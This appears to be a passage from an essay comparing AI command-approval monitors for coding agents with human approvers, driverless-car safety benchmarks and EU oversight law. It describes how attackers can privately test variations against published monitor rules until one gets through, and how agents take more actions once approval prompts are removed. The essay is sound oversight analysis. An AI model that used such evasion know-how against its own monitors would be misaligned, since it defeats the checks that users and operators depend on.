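The most serious objection to the typical-user standard is that outperforming people who barely look proves little. A monitor that missed 80% of the dangerous commands would still have beaten Anthropic's testers. Developers can also make this standard easier to meet, because they design the approval prompts. Hossain and colleagues found that people miss more when a prompt tells them less, so uninformative prompts will make a company's monitor look better by comparison.

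A monitor could also have a lower miss rate than people and still do more harm, partly because it can repeat the same error for many users. Auto mode uses the same instructions for interpreting commands and consent for everyone, although organisations can customise what it trusts and blocks. Suppose 20 people each receive the same malicious command, and each has the testers' 13.6% chance of denying it. If they decide independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will deny it. A monitor that misjudges the command may let it through on all 20 computers.

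The 20 people have an advantage only if whoever denies the command also warns the others. A monitor's repeated errors are also easier to correct than users' inattention, which no update can fix. When Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic could strengthen the monitor for all its users at once.

Attackers can also study a monitor. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's source code, and anyone with Claude Code can print auto mode's default rules. An attacker can try variations of an attack in private until one works, then use it on many people. A low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will stop a determined attacker. People also fall for rehearsed deception, but nobody can run thousands of trials on a copy of a particular approver. Publishing the code also helps defenders look for weaknesses, but Trębacz and colleagues don't expect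 monitors of this kind to ever provide firm guarantees.

Agents may also take more actions when nobody has to approve them. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and one of Anthropic's customers, Nuro, runs research agents overnight. What matters for total harm is

dangerous actions allowed = actions taken × prevalence × miss rate

If a monitor halves the miss rate but the agent takes twice as many actions, just as many dangerous ones go ahead. In the experiment with testers, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions under auto mode for as many to go ahead as under human approval. That increase seems unlikely when a user just stops approving each action by hand, but less so when a company starts running agents all night. The extra actions also get more work done, so harm per finished task may be a fairer measure, except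 where total damage matters more.

The last concern is accountability. If a person approves a command that deletes a database, the employer knows who made the decision. Responsibility is harder to assign when a monitor approves the command, because the developer wrote the rules, the employer chose the setting and the user may never have seen the command. But if hardly anyone reads the prompts, the human approver was never much of a safeguard, and holding them responsible does little to prevent the next accident.

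These are good reasons not to call a monitor safe just because it beats typical users, but they are weaker reasons to keep the approval prompts, because rejecting the monitor leaves typical users' errors in place.

### A careful expert

Some organisations have reviewers who read each command carefully and understand it. For these organisations, a careful expert is the right comparison, because that is the safeguard a monitor would replace. The expert standard also gives developers a target once their monitors outperform typical users.

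An idealized human baseline can keep a worse safeguard in place. Suppose a company believes its engineers miss 5% of dangerous actions and rejects a monitor that misses 15%. If the engineers actually miss 60%, they will let through four times as many dangerous actions as the monitor would have. None of the approval experiments tested careful experts at work, so a company that assumes 5% is guessing.

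The company could measure how often its engineers miss dangerous commands by planting test commands among their ordinary approval prompts. If they miss only 5%, the company has good reason to keep them as reviewers. Without that evidence, it shouldn't reject a monitor for doing worse than an assumed 5% miss rate.

### A fixed limit on harm

The argument for setting a limit without reference to people is that losing a customer database harms a company just as much if a person would have lost it too. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a month, and it can tolerate only one going ahead. Its monitor must miss no more than 1%, however badly people do. A monitor that missed 11% would let through 11 a month and fail this standard, even though it was far better than Anthropic's testers.

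Limits can also apply to individual actions. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes controls on agents that include simple caps on the number of database rows an action may touch, the amount of money it may involve or the number of outside recipients it may reach. A more elaborate version gives the agent a budget. If an action would exceed it, the system substitutes a safer one, such as showing a proposed change without making it.

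Auto mode's absolute bans, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside service, are limits too, and organisations can add their own. But a language model enforces them, so a ban works only if the model detects that a command breaks it, a weakness that a program that counts rows doesn't have.

Simple caps are crude, however, because deleting 10,000 rows of test data may be harmless, while changing one row of payroll data could be serious. An agent could also do a lot of damage through many small actions that each stay under the cap. Setting the cap requires deciding how much harm is tolerable, which is partly a value judgment.

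A budget helps with the small actions because it counts them together. The other problems are less serious if the limits cover only losses the organisation can't tolerate and a monitor or a person judges everything else. If neither can meet the limit, the organisation can withhold access, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one.

### Two human benchmarks for driverless cars

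Developers of driverless cars have faced the same choice for longer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has compared its cars with both actual human drivers and an idealized one.

The first comparison uses crash counts. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Per million miles, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

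The human figures come from police records, which include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The comparison may also depend on which crashes are counted. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but had more than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they count a different kind of crash and run to 2026.

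This comparison measures whether the roads are safer with these cars than with the drivers they replace. It requires many miles of driving on public roads, so it can't show whether a new system is ready to drive there.

Waymo's NIEON model simulates a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the traffic conflict. Waymo (2022) describes using it to help decide when to remove the human from the driver's seat, and later to evaluate new software. NIEON is an idealized baseline, since no real driver is always attentive.

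*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. It simulated how Waymo's software and NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, would have responded to the other driver's dangerous behaviour. Waymo's software prevented a collision in 12 of 16 conflicts, and NIEON did so in 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

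This comparison tests whether the software responds at least as well as an attentive driver once someone else has created a danger. It doesn't measure which of them gets into fewer dangerous situations, because the simulated driver starts with the same speed and position as Waymo's car. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model of a careful and competent driver that can also anticipate risks and avoid conflicts.

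Regulators have mostly chosen a standard between the average driver and the ideal one. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that driverless vehicles be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was still too low. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher one, and that imposing one could delay the safety benefits.

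According to UN News (2026), UN rules for driverless vehicles require a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and require its manufacturer to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The second requirement isn't defined by human performance, but it is much vaguer than a numerical limit.

#### Where the analogy fails

Doing better than the average person is a much more demanding standard for driving than for approving agent actions. Waymo's benchmark implies that people drive about 265,000 miles per injury crash, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

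Injury crashes are also easier to count than harmful agent actions, because they usually leave evidence, and police and insurers keep records. A leaked password may go unnoticed for months. An idealized approver is harder to simulate than an idealized driver, because everyone wants to avoid a collision, but whether to allow a force push depends on what the user wanted. A monitor may also face attackers who study it for weaknesses, whereas other motorists rarely study a car's software to find a way to make it crash.

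Approvers also have a different job from drivers. They are more like the safety operators who sit in self-driving test cars and take over when the car makes a mistake. Neither of Waymo's comparisons measures how well safety operators do.

### What European law expects of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring. Most coding agents probably don't fall into this category, but an agent used for a high-risk purpose could. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

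- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it operates
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

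Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it seems to allow a monitor to review individual actions under a person who can intervene and stop the agent, but not a monitor without any human oversight. The article also doesn't set a maximum miss rate for overseers.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

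Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 policy documents and argues that they assume abilities people lack. In the research Green cites, people often defer to automated advice and tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust incorrect advice more. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and context of use contribute to the bias.

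Some guidance in Green's survey treats a decision as fully automated if the overseer agrees with the algorithm too often. By that test, Claude Code users who approve 97% of prompts might not count as overseers. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the users' miss rate would be a better test.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems seem safe and shifts the blame to the people operating them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, since they had chosen to use an unreliable system. A company could similarly blame an employee for approving a destructive command, even though it had asked that employee to review hundreds of prompts a day.

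Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions and recommendations, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An agent's command may be easier to check, so the findings might not fully apply to approvers. The findings also have exceptions. Staff at a child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people sometimes do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice.

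Green would require government agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, include evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after public review. An organisation that uses AI agents could adopt the evidence requirement by measuring how often its approvers miss dangerous actions before relying on them, and doing the same for a monitor. Green also argues that agencies should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent human overrides. For an agent that often proposes dangerous actions, that would mean fixing the agent or restricting its access instead of adding more approval prompts.
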